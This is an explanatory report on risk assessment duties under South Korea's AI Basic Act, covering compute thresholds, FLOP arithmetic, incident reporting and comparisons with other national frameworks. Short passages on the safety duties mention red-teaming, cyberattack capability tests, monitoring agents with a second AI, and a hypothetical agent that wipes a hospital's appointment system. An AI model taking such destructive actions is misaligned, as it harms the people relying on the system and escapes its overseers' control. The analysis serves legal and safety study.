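# Risk assessment obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act and other national frameworks

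## What a legal duty to assess AI risk consists of

A legal duty to assess AI risk requires a company to identify how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause harm and to judge how likely and how severe each harm would be. Aircraft makers and drug companies have had similar duties for decades. These duties are new for AI, and governments disagree about most aspects of them, including which systems to cover, which company should do the assessment, and whether it should be compulsory at all.

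The law professor Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, divides countries into two groups. The European Union, South Korea, Brazil, Vietnam and several others have passed or are drafting horizontal laws, which apply one set of rules to AI across the whole economy. Britain, Japan, Singapore, India and Switzerland mostly adapt each sector's existing rules. Park is wary of horizontal laws because the harms AI causes differ a great deal between fields and are hard to separate from the older harms that banking or medical regulators already police, so a single AI law tends to regulate the same thing twice.

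South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, dates from 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Park calls it the first horizontal AI law to come fully into force. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it. A binding presidential decree, the Enforcement Decree, fills in thresholds and procedures. Readers often can't tell from the Act alone whether a duty applies, because the threshold that decides this is in the decree. Below the decree, ministerial notices set out how to comply, and non-binding guidelines offer methods and examples.

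An invented case makes these rules easier to compare. A developer trains a general-purpose model (the example model) using 1.2 x 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). This is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. A bank (the example bank) buys access to the model and uses it to score people who apply for loans. The bank has not trained any model itself, and the developer has never seen a loan application.

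### The five parts of a duty

Each of these duties has the same five parts: what triggers it, which company it applies to, what that company must do, who receives the result, and what happens if the company does nothing.

A duty to assess risk usually depends on either the amount of compute used to train a model or the field in which a system is used. Korean law uses both triggers, each for a separate set of duties. High-performance AI starts at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria. The example model exceeds the compute threshold by a fifth but would still have to meet the other criteria. High-impact AI depends on what people do with the system. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment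 of Trust*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten fields, including drinking water, nuclear facilities and school assessment, and allows the Enforcement Decree to add more. The list explicitly names loan assessments. The system must also have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

Either trigger can apply without the other. A small credit-scoring model trained on a laptop could meet the second but would fall far short of the first. The example model could meet only the first if it were used to write dialogue for a video game.

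Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do. A field of use indicates something about the stakes, but its boundaries are unclear. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (roughly, "How far does high-impact AI extend?"; 김, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, covers a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 where the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed the doubtful cases. If loan screening counts as high-impact, it is unclear whether setting insurance premiums or automated investing also does. If hiring counts, the same question arises for other personnel decisions. It is also unclear how much an AI score must have influenced a decision for the system to count when a member of staff sees the score and then makes the final decision.

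A third kind of trigger, designation by the state, is so far only a proposal in Korea. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One of them would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

A legal duty to assess AI risk also has to specify who bears it. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the lawyer Eichen, explains that the Act regulates two kinds of business. Developers develop and provide AI, while deploying operators offer products or services built on somebody else's AI. The Act also covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in Korea, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

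On paper, this gives the example one developer and one deploying operator, but the word "provide" makes the classification less certain in practice. Kang's case was a lender that builds its own AI and screens loan applications with it. Because the lender provides customers with loans and keeps the AI in-house, it could argue that it is neither a developer nor a deploying operator and has no obligations under the Act. Kang claimed only that the text leaves room for this argument and that lawmakers should close the gap, not that the argument is right. The example bank has a slightly weaker argument because it uses another company's model and so looks more like a deploying operator, but it too could say that its customers receive a loan and not an AI service.

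Park finds a related fault in MSIT's rulemaking, which Park reads as shifting the Act's protection away from "affected persons" and towards "users", a group that includes companies further down the supply chain. On this reading, the developer in the example must protect the bank, even though the bank controls how the scoring works. It is less clear how the scheme protects the loan applicant.

A legal duty to assess AI risk can require a company to take several steps. To *identify* a risk, a bank that uses a model to screen applicants has to notice that the model might give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. To *assess* the risk, the bank estimates how many applicants this affects and how much a wrong refusal would harm them. It can *mitigate* the risk by changing the model's inputs or by sending those applications to a person. It may then have to *document* these steps,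 and perhaps *report* them to someone outside the bank. A law can end the duty after any of these steps. If the duty ends at assessment, a company can accurately assess a serious risk and continue using the model without reducing that risk.

The legal publisher Chambers summarises Korea's duty for high-performance AI as identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks throughout the system's life cycle, running a risk management system, and submitting the results of both to MSIT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under which a company would report three months after confirmation, one month after a material change or a new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and every year from then on.

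An assessment can go to a ministry, to the public or to the people it concerns, or it can stay in the company's files, and what it can achieve depends on who receives it. A ministry can compare companies and order changes, but it will not contest an individual refusal on an applicant's behalf. To contest a refusal, as Kang pointed out, the applicant has to know that an AI was involved, which depends on a separate duty of notice. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree would exempt AI that a business uses solely for its own internal purposes from the transparency duties. A lender could avoid those duties if it counts its scoring system as internal.

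The last element of the duty is the consequences of breaching it. The Act provides for fact-finding investigations (Article 40) and administrative fines (Article 43), according to the official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, 2026). Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $22,500, which IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* dismisses as nominal. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year, starting in 2026, in which MSIT generally defers investigations and fines unless a case involves serious social harm such as loss of life. A fine paid to the state also does not compensate a person whom the bank wrongly turned down. At the November seminar, Chung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said that the Act covers compensation too thinly and that lawmakers need to work out how it connects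 to existing damages law and insurance.

### Three strengths of wording

The same five parts can impose a strict obligation or almost none, depending on the verb phrase that introduces them. If a law says that a bank *shall* assess how its scoring affects applicants' rights, a bank with no assessment has broken the law, whatever its reason. If the law says that the bank *shall endeavour to* assess those effects, a bank with no assessment may still have complied, provided it made a reasonable attempt. An official who wants to act against it has to show a lack of effort, which is much harder than showing that a document does not exist. If assessment is *voluntary*, the ministry publishes a method and invites banks to use it, and a bank can ignore the invitation without breaking the law.

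The Korean Act contains both a binding duty and a duty to make efforts. Article 32, on the safety of high-performance AI, uses "shall", while Article 35, on impact assessment for high-impact AI, uses "shall endeavour to". The Korean phrase in Article 35 literally means "must make efforts", so people reading it in English can mistake it for a binding duty to carry out the assessment. Summaries also blur the difference. Cooley writes that operators "may be required" to act under Article 32, while Chambers writes "must". In Singapore and the United Kingdom, the testing of advanced AI normally rests on soft law, meaning guidance, codes and commitments that a state promotes without legal sanctions.

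A legal duty can be strongly worded but weakly sanctioned. A mandatory duty backed by a small fine that nobody is collecting yet may have less effect than a voluntary code that a bank's biggest customers insist on. A statute can also contain hardly any compulsion. Park describes the approach of Japan's 2025 AI law as soft law, relying on government guidance and cooperation where other laws use penalties.

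Kang told the seminar that some Korean firms are thinking of voluntarily managing services that fall outside the high-impact category, but could still hurt consumers, as a "medium-risk" group. This is one lawyer's account of their plans, so it is weak evidence of what firms actually do.

### Assessing a model and assessing a use

Laws that ask for a "risk assessment" can mean two quite different pieces of work.

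One kind of assessment, the dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. Testers might give the example model a piece of software with a known security flaw, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. They need access to the model and a good deal of skill, but they don't need to know who the customers are, because the result doesn't depend on who buys the model.

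The other kind, an impact assessment, is a documented study of how a particular use of AI may affect people and their rights. For the example bank, it would cover who applies for loans, how often the score is wrong, whether it is wrong more often for some groups than others, and what a person can do after a refusal. Most of this information is in the bank's own records, which the developer cannot see.

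Neither assessment can replace the other. The example model could score young applicants unfairly even if it failed every attempt at a cyberattack. It could also score everyone fairly and be very good at breaking into computers, an ability the bank would have no reason to notice.

A law might require only one of these assessments partly because of who holds the information. A developer with thousands of customers cannot study every use, and a bank cannot usually run a serious weapons or cyber evaluation on a model it rents. The larger reason is disagreement about where the danger lies. If the worst harms come from what a model makes possible, including for someone who steals or misuses it, a study of lawful uses will miss them, and checking a few developers also costs less than checking every company that deploys AI. If most harm comes from ordinary decisions about credit, jobs and medical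 care, it makes more sense to examine those decisions rather than the technology. India's guidelines of November 2025, as Park reports them, explicitly take the second view, saying that sector regulators should govern the applications of AI and that the state should not regulate the underlying technology. The British white paper of 2023 also ties regulation to outcomes in particular applications. A country where nobody trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, has a further practical reason to focus on applications, since the developers it would want to inspect are all abroad.

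Korean law includes both kinds of assessment, but the firm duty applies to large models, while the rights-based impact assessment has softer wording. The firm duty covers risks in general, not just capabilities, and a broad impact on fundamental rights is one of the conditions for falling under it. According to 안, the sponsors of the designation bill argue that the rules for models are still too weak, because current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks proper safety management for high-risk models. Park wants lawmakers to keep rules for underlying AI systems separate from rules for the products and services that run on them. The example shows why this is appealing, since the developer and the bank know different things. If a rule requires "a risk assessment" from both without saying which kind, they will probably each produce a vague document.

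### Where each country stands

The table gives each instrument's type and its status as of December 2026, but the evidence is older for some rows than for others. The most recent is for South Korea. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported on 6 November that the country's national AI strategy committee had decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and to focus on clarifying companies' duties rather than adding to them. The committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months.

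The entries for Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Vietnam and Canada follow Park's survey from the spring of 2026. By then Brazil's bill had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies, so its row is the most likely to be out of date. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025), which covers everything from research to use, took effect on 1 March 2026. Canada's bill expired when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The British row follows the 2023 white paper, and the rows for Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Australia reflect decisions from the winter of 2025–26.

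| Country | Type of instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Statute with a binding decree | In force |
| Japan | Statute, soft-law approach | In force |
| Singapore | Guidance and testing frameworks | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Policy and testing by a state institute | Voluntary |
| Brazil | Bill | Pending |
| Vietnam | Statute | In force |
| Kazakhstan | Statute | In force |
| Taiwan | Statute | In force |
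| Canada | Bill | Dropped |
| Australia | Proposed mandatory rules | Dropped |

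## Deciding whether a model meets South Korea's compute threshold

A company that has trained a very large model first has to find out whether it falls under Article 32, the AI Basic Act's article on high-performance AI. The Enforcement Decree's conditions are these, according to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a filing with MSIT by a software trade body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft:

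- The cumulative compute of the AI's training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The business builds and operates the AI with the most advanced technology.
- The AI carries a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

### "And" or "or"

A model has to meet every condition. BSA states this explicitly, and ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that MSIT took the same position in its announcement of 21 January 2026.

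Some of the confusion comes from the drafts. In the draft decree that Chambers summarised, Article 23(1) gave the compute figure and left the minister to set further criteria that would take account of the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts described the drafts as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. An "or" would let MSIT bring a small model under the rule if it considered the model risky, whereas an "and" excludes any model below the compute figure. BSA lists the conditions but a page later writes as though passing the compute figure were enough.

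Officials have described the test more loosely. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters on 20 January that MSIT would judge compute, the level of technology and other conditions together, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). The broadcaster SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* adds the AI's design goals to these factors. When factors are weighed together, a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another, which a checklist doesn't allow. In practice, MSIT will probably combine the two approaches. A model at 9 x 10^25 FLOP is below the 10^26 threshold regardless of the other factors, but the conditions on technology and effects have no numerical threshold and so require judgement.

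It is less clear who decides whether a model meets the threshold. Only the developer knows how much compute it used, so it has to make the first judgement. A company in doubt can ask the support desk at the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which helps businesses work out whether the law covers their systems, according to The Korea Herald. MSIT's official list of articles has a heading for confirming high-impact AI (Article 33) but none for confirming high-performance AI. However, the reporting deadlines in the 2025 draft notice ran from a "confirmation", so MSIT may have intended to include such a step in lower-level rules. The sponsors of the designation bill seem to think MSIT currently lacks adequate power to designate such models.

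The example developer can check the compute condition with arithmetic. If its model is among the best of its time, the model presumably uses the most advanced technology too. It is harder to predict whether the model meets the condition on effects. A general-purpose model that banks, hospitals and employers all build on could plainly have broad effects, but the developer could reply that any serious effect comes from what those customers do with it. A cautious developer would assume that Article 32 applies.

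### Adding up the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with a rule of thumb:

C = 6 x N x D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which is another 4.

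Suppose the example model has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Then C is 6 x (10^12) x (2 x 10^13), or 1.2 x 10^26.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 x 10^26 | Met |
| Smaller model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 x 10^25 | Not met |
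| Mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters in total | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 x 10^24 | Not met |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of its network, so N should count only the active parameters, the ones each token passes through. The mixture-of-experts model in the last row of the table has as many total parameters as the example model and was trained on as much text, but it took a twentieth of the compute. A parameter count in a press release is therefore a poor guide to whether Korean law applies.

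The 10^26 threshold can also be expressed in chips and days. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Real training runs lose a lot of that to waiting and moving data. At an assumed 40% of peak, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does 4 x 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The example model would take 35 days on the same cluster. A company with 1,000 of the chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26.

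The threshold is often wrongly described as a speed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, defines high-performance AI as a system with a computing capability of 10^26 operations *per second*. By the same figures, a developer would need about 100 billion H100s running at full speed to reach that rate. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" means a number of operations and "FLOPS" means operations per second, and even Korean news reports of MSIT's announcement print "FLOPS". The threshold is defined as "cumulative", so a model trained on a slow cluster will also pass it if training runs for long enough.

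South Korea's threshold is ten times higher than the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for general-purpose models with systemic risk. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* wrongly advises companies that the Korean threshold mirrors the EU's. The smaller model in the table is above the EU threshold but well below the Korean one, so a company that reused its EU answer for South Korea would wrongly conclude that the Korean threshold's duties applied to it.

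### What counts as training

The rule of thumb describes one pass over a fixed set of text. Developers now do much more to a model before releasing it, and some models may meet the compute threshold only if that extra work counts.

MSIT planned to use a ministerial notice to set the method for counting compute towards the threshold. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) dates the first drafts of the notices to 17 September 2025. The safety notice was still a draft when BSA commented on it eleven months later. By then the Act had been in force for seven months, so developers were subject to a binding threshold without a binding way to count compute towards it.

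Under Article 3(2) of the draft that BSA reviewed, all training-related computation counts, specifically including data preprocessing and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data). A business may exclude computation that made no material contribution to an actual improvement in the AI's performance, but BSA rightly objects that "material contribution" is undefined. A training run that crashed and was discarded would presumably be excluded. Other cases are less clear, and a developer whose total is 1.05 x 10^26, just over the threshold, has a strong incentive to claim that some of its computation made no material contribution.

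**Fine-tuning** usually adds very little compute. If the example bank fine-tuned the example model on a billion tokens of old loan files, it would use 6 x 10^21 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of what the developer used. But fine-tuning can push a model that is just under the threshold over it. Under Article 3(1) of the draft, a business that brings an AI into the covered group by substantially modifying it takes on all the duties in Article 32. If a base model took 9.7 x 10^25 FLOP to train and a second company added 4 x 10^24, the total would be 1.01 x 10^26. Assuming the other conditions hold, the second company would have to assess risks across the model's whole life, including original training that it never saw, while the company that built the base model would have no duties because its own version is under the threshold.

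BSA wants to limit the second company's duty to the risks that its own changes create, which would be fairer to that company. But BSA also asks MSIT not to hold the base model's developer automatically responsible for what happens downstream. If MSIT accepted both requests, nobody would have to assess the base model. The example bank doesn't face this problem, because the example model was over the compute threshold before the bank changed it.

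In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Producing the attempts takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table starts at 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP. A very heavy round of reinforcement learning, over 20 trillion tokens, would add 4.8 x 10^25 for the learning itself, bringing the total to 8.4 x 10^25, which is below the threshold. Producing the attempts would add another 1.6 x 10^25, bringing the total to exactly 10^26. The model therefore meets the threshold only if the attempts count, and the phrase "all training-related computation" suggests that they do. A developer might argue that most of the attempts failed and contributed nothing, although training often uses the failures as well.

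**Synthetic data and distillation.** Developers also train models on text generated by other models. Generating 5 trillion tokens of training text with a trillion-parameter model takes about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. This compute may or may not count as preprocessing, and if the text came from another company's model, the developer may not know how much compute was used.

What counts towards a model's training compute matters even more with distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 x 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold, yet the student can gain much of a far larger teacher's capability. If the teacher's training counts towards the student's total, many small models would meet the compute condition. If it doesn't, developers can legally use distillation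 to stay below the threshold. The clause as BSA quotes it doesn't mention distillation.

BSA points out that neither the Act nor the draft notice makes clear whether Article 32 covers models or systems. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or a translation app, that combines one or more models with other parts. One language model can be part of hundreds of systems. A system might also combine two models trained with 6 x 10^25 FLOP each, and it is unclear whether the law would add the two figures together. BSA wants the duty to apply to models, and it has the better argument, because training compute is a property of a model and makes little sense as a measure of an app.

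### Did any model qualify in January 2026?

Two days before the Act took effect, Kim told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. The Korea Herald reported this as the government's belief, and SBS wrote that there was effectively no such model.

After the Act came into force, the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, described the safety duty as a precaution against the sudden arrival of superintelligence in a social media post that ZDNet Korea (2026) quoted. He wrote that even the leading global companies had not reached superintelligence, and that superintelligent AI of around 10^26 FLOP does not currently exist.

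If Ryu meant that nobody had trained a model with that much compute, he was almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train published models, had already put Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates like this can be far off, but this one would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. A run of that size would take about 19 weeks on the cluster of 100,000 H100s described above, which is long but possible.

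Ryu may have meant only that no *superintelligent* AI exists at that scale. Grok 3 is certainly not superintelligent, so the statement would be accurate, but this reading weakens the argument because superintelligence is not one of the decree's conditions. And if a model can be trained with more than four times the threshold compute without being superintelligent, then 10^26 FLOP doesn't mark the point at which Ryu says the law will begin to apply.

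Kim's claim is harder to refute because it covers all the conditions together. For it to be true, every model above 10^26 FLOP must have failed the condition on technology or the one on effects. Grok 3 was nearly a year old by then, so its technology was arguably no longer the most advanced, but the same can't be said of the best models of January 2026. If any of them exceeded the compute threshold, which seems likely given what xAI had done a year earlier, Kim's claim requires MSIT to have judged that it carried no risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or rights. That is a strong conclusion about a system with millions of users, and the press accounts of the briefing give no model-by-model reasoning for it. Kim's claim is still plausible as a description of how MSIT interprets its own conditions, but outsiders can't check it.

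The claim became harder to maintain over the summer. *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026) describes how two developments set off a debate in Korea about slowing AI development: a run of safety incidents with frontier models, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company presented as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. Astra clearly uses the most advanced technology.

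It is unclear whether MSIT has classed any model as high-performance since then. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded to the debate on 16 September. As quoted by 박 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*, he wanted Korea to speed up research and industrial use while keeping effective safeguards against the risks. He argued that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is still catching up than for one that leads. The rulemaking news that week was about high-impact AI, the Act's other category. 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported that the government was revising its guidelines on it. BSA's August filing argues over Article 32 clause by clause and names no model as covered, but this is weak evidence that none is, since a trade body has no reason to volunteer its members' products.

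MSIT also has a political reason to hold back. In the same January post, Ryu promised that Korea would watch other countries and would not be the first to apply any regulation. That promise was easier to make in January than it would be now. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), by November the EU and leading American states had turned voluntary safety management into legal duties for frontier developers, and New York had begun registering the companies its law will cover.

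### Is compute a sensible trigger?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. A company that books 100,000 chips for a month can work out the rough total and start its risk assessment while the model is still training, whereas tests cannot be run until there is a model to test. Compute is also fairly easy to check afterwards, because large training runs leave records of chips, electricity and payments.

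A high threshold also exempts small companies from the duty. SBS cites an MSIT survey that counted about 2,500 AI companies in Korea, about 1,800 of which are covered by the Act. Very few of them could attempt a training run that would take eight years on 1,000 H100s.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, lists compute thresholds among the Act's "blunt obligations" and argues for oversight based on how systems perform. The Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), adds that such rules increase administrative work without making companies meaningfully more accountable.

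The complaint about paperwork is not very persuasive for Article 32. MSIT said in January that the article covered nobody, and even if that was wrong, the companies it would cover can afford month-long runs on 100,000 chips. ITIF's criticism of the labelling rules is stronger, because those rules apply to ordinary businesses. Oversight based on performance also needs a way to choose which models to test, since nobody can run serious dangerous-capability evaluations on every model. Compute is an easy way to choose them, and the tests can then assess capabilities that compute can't measure.

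The compute threshold is a blunt measure. What a model can do also depends on its data, its developer's methods and how long it can work on a problem when used, and a count of training operations measures none of these. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that would have looked alarming when the government chose it. Chips also keep improving, so more unremarkable models will exceed the threshold.

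The decree's other conditions can exclude a model above the compute threshold, but they can't bring in one below it. A model that passes 10^26 FLOP still falls outside Article 32 if its technology isn't the most advanced or its effects aren't serious. Because a model has to meet every condition, a distilled model at 2 x 10^24 FLOP also falls outside, even if it is very good at hacking into power stations. To cover it, lawmakers would need an alternative to the compute threshold, such as the designation power in the bill from this summer. That would make the law less certain, because a developer could no longer rule itself out by calculating compute alone.

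The condition on technology uses a relative standard, "most advanced", so a covered model could drop out of the category just because a better one was released, even if the old model and its number of users stayed the same. The conditions leave open whether its developer could then stop managing the risks.

These rules may change. MSIT set up a study group in March 2026 to consider improvements to the Act. BSA, a participant, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should attach to models or systems, and who should bear it. BSA asked MSIT to hold back the safety notice until the group has finished, so that companies don't build their procedures around rules that may soon be replaced. A delay would suit BSA's members, and it would leave developers near the threshold without a binding method for counting compute.

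## Carrying out the safety duties for high-performance AI in South Korea

Article 32 requires the developer of a covered model to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the AI's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. The article leaves the details to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft when BSA commented on it in August 2026. Companies already had a non-binding safety guideline by then, but BSA complains that the draft doesn't explain how the notice relates to it. A developer that built its procedures around the guideline can't be sure that they will satisfy the notice.

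The August draft also differs from the September 2025 drafts that many law-firm summaries describe, most visibly in its deadlines for reporting incidents. MSIT could still change the August draft. The discussion below assumes that the example model counts as high-performance AI.

### Identifying, assessing and mitigating risks

The draft notice defines risk as the possibility that AI will infringe someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any point in its life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. BSA reads Article 32 as including development and training in the life cycle, so the developer would have to start the assessment before launch. For instance, it would have to examine the training data as well as how customers later use the model.

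Suppose the developer wants to assess the risk that people will use the example model to break into computers. Its testers give the model 200 vulnerable programs and it breaks into 30 of them, a success rate of 15%. This measures the model's capability, but the draft's definition also includes the likelihood of harm, which depends on users and safeguards. If the model has 10 million weekly users and one in 100,000 attempts a break-in each week, there are 100 attempts a week. If the safeguards block 95% of them, 5 get through each week, and at a 15% success rate that leads to about 39 successful break-ins a year. Safeguards that block 99% would reduce this to about 8.

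All of these inputs are invented, and a real developer would be very unsure of most of them. The calculation still shows where the legal duty becomes vague. Going from 39 break-ins to 8 is clearly mitigation, but Article 32 has no threshold for deciding whether 8 is few enough.

The definition covers any harm to life, safety or rights, which is broad enough to include harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although it doesn't name them. Baker Botts lists bias, misuse, autonomy and transparency among the risks that the 2025 drafts addressed. Misuse would include asking for help with a weapon, and autonomy presumably includes a system acting outside its developer's control.

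The good practices in the 2025 draft guideline included monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The drafts also mapped their requirements onto the EU's AI Act, Korean technical standards and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that already follows one of these could probably reuse much of that work.

Article 32 doesn't prescribe a specific dangerous-capability evaluation, and a non-binding guideline can't make one compulsory. BSA objects to most of the burdens in the draft notice but doesn't mention such an evaluation. The developer therefore seems free to choose its own tests. A company that pays security experts to spend months attacking its model could claim to have assessed the risk, but so could one that gives its model fifty multiple-choice questions.

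The choice of test matters more now that models carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Kim Myung-joo, who directs the Korean AI Safety Institute, told 김 in November 2026 that checking answers to fixed questions reveals little about what an AI agent will do. An agent is a system that runs programs and uses outside services to complete a task. Kim wants evaluators to watch agents work through whole tasks in a simulated environment. For cyberattacks, evaluators would follow the model from finding a weakness to reaching its target, instead of giving it separate security puzzles as older tests did.

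Kim also distinguishes mistakes that are easy to undo from those that aren't. He recommends that a person approve an action before an agent deletes important files or spends money, and that a second AI monitor the agent, since people can't follow every step. Article 32 requires neither measure. A June 2026 bill described by 안 would turn part of his advice into law by requiring businesses to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to other systems.

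### Responding to a safety incident

The draft notice defines an AI-related safety incident as a case where a fault or similar problem in the AI makes a risk materialise, or where serious harm to public safety occurs. Under Article 8(3) of the draft, the developer then has to send MSIT three reports:

- Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a report that it has happened.
- Within 7 days of that report, an account of the initial response.
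- Within 15 days of that report, the outcome, including the cause, the scale of the damage, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

If an agent built on the example model wipes a hospital's appointment system and the developer finds out at 9 a.m. on 1 June, the developer must notify MSIT by 9 a.m. on 2 June. If it files on 2 June, the account of its initial response is due by 9 June and the final report by 17 June.

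The 2025 draft allowed seven days after a serious incident, so MSIT has shortened the first deadline considerably. BSA wants a longer deadline and cites the rules in the EU and California, which it summarises as follows.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, draft of August 2026 | 24 hours for the first report, then 7 and 15 days | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days if the incident may have caused a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
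| California, frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

A day should be enough for the first report, which only has to tell MSIT that an incident has happened. Korean companies already have to report network intrusions within 24 hours. BSA's objection to the final report's deadline is stronger. Working out why a very large model did something can take months, and a company that has to give a cause within 15 days may guess. BSA would replace the fixed deadline with "as soon as practicable", but a company could then put off an embarrassing report almost indefinitely. Requiring an interim report at 15 days and a full one later would solve most of the problem.

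BSA's strongest objection is to the definition of an incident. The Korean constitution protects equality, privacy, expression, property and the choice of an occupation, among other things, and the draft doesn't specify how serious an infringement has to be. Suppose the example bank discovers that the model gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment and that it has wrongly refused 40 people. This arguably infringes their right to equality, so it could be an incident that the developer must report within a day. It could also be an ordinary error that the bank only has to correct. BSA wants MSIT to limit incidents to death, serious injury and major financial loss. That would make the rule much clearer but exclude most of the harm a credit-scoring system can do, since one wrongly refused loan is rarely a major loss.

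According to BSA, a broad definition could also lead companies to assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. Legally, this wouldn't work well, because under the draft's definition a harm can be an incident whether or not the company had listed it beforehand. But it could still reduce reporting in practice, because a company that never checks scores for bias is unlikely to find any, and the 24 hours only start when it learns of an incident.

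The draft doesn't specify whether "learning" of an incident means suspecting it, reasonably believing it happened or confirming it. BSA asks that it mean confirming. That would spare MSIT many false alarms, but would also let a company delay the deadline by delaying its own investigation. Reasonable belief would be a sensible compromise.

In the same example, the bank would notice the 40 wrong refusals long before the developer, but it has no Article 32 duties. BSA asks MSIT to specify which company must report and not to penalise a company for an incident it couldn't reasonably have known about. That exemption would leave many incidents unreported unless MSIT also required customers to tell developers about them. The developer could instead write this requirement into its contract with the bank.

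To find a cause, the developer also needs logs, which record the instructions an AI received and what it did. Kim Myung-joo argues that without logs, investigators can't tell a bad instruction from a bad decision by the AI. The bank may well hold the loan system's logs, so the contract should cover them too.

The rest of the incident system is closer to ordinary operations. Under the 2025 drafts, as Baker Botts describes them, companies were expected to monitor in real time, define levels of severity, stop or roll back a faulty release, notify users and update their risk records afterwards. BSA asks MSIT to let companies use their existing cybersecurity procedures for this, which seems reasonable for break-ins and misuse. Those procedures would be less helpful in the case of the 40 loan applicants because nobody attacked the bank.

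### Submitting the results to MSIT

Developers file incident reports in addition to regularly submitting results. Under the timetable in the 2025 draft, a developer whose model was confirmed as covered on 1 March would submit results by 1 June and every year after that. If it retrained the model on 10 September and materially changed the model's capabilities, it would also have to submit results by 10 October, so a developer that made material changes every month would have a submission due every month.

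In its filing on the 2026 draft, BSA disputes the incident deadlines but does not mention the regular ones. The regular deadlines may be unchanged, since BSA tends to object to deadlines it dislikes, but this is only an inference.

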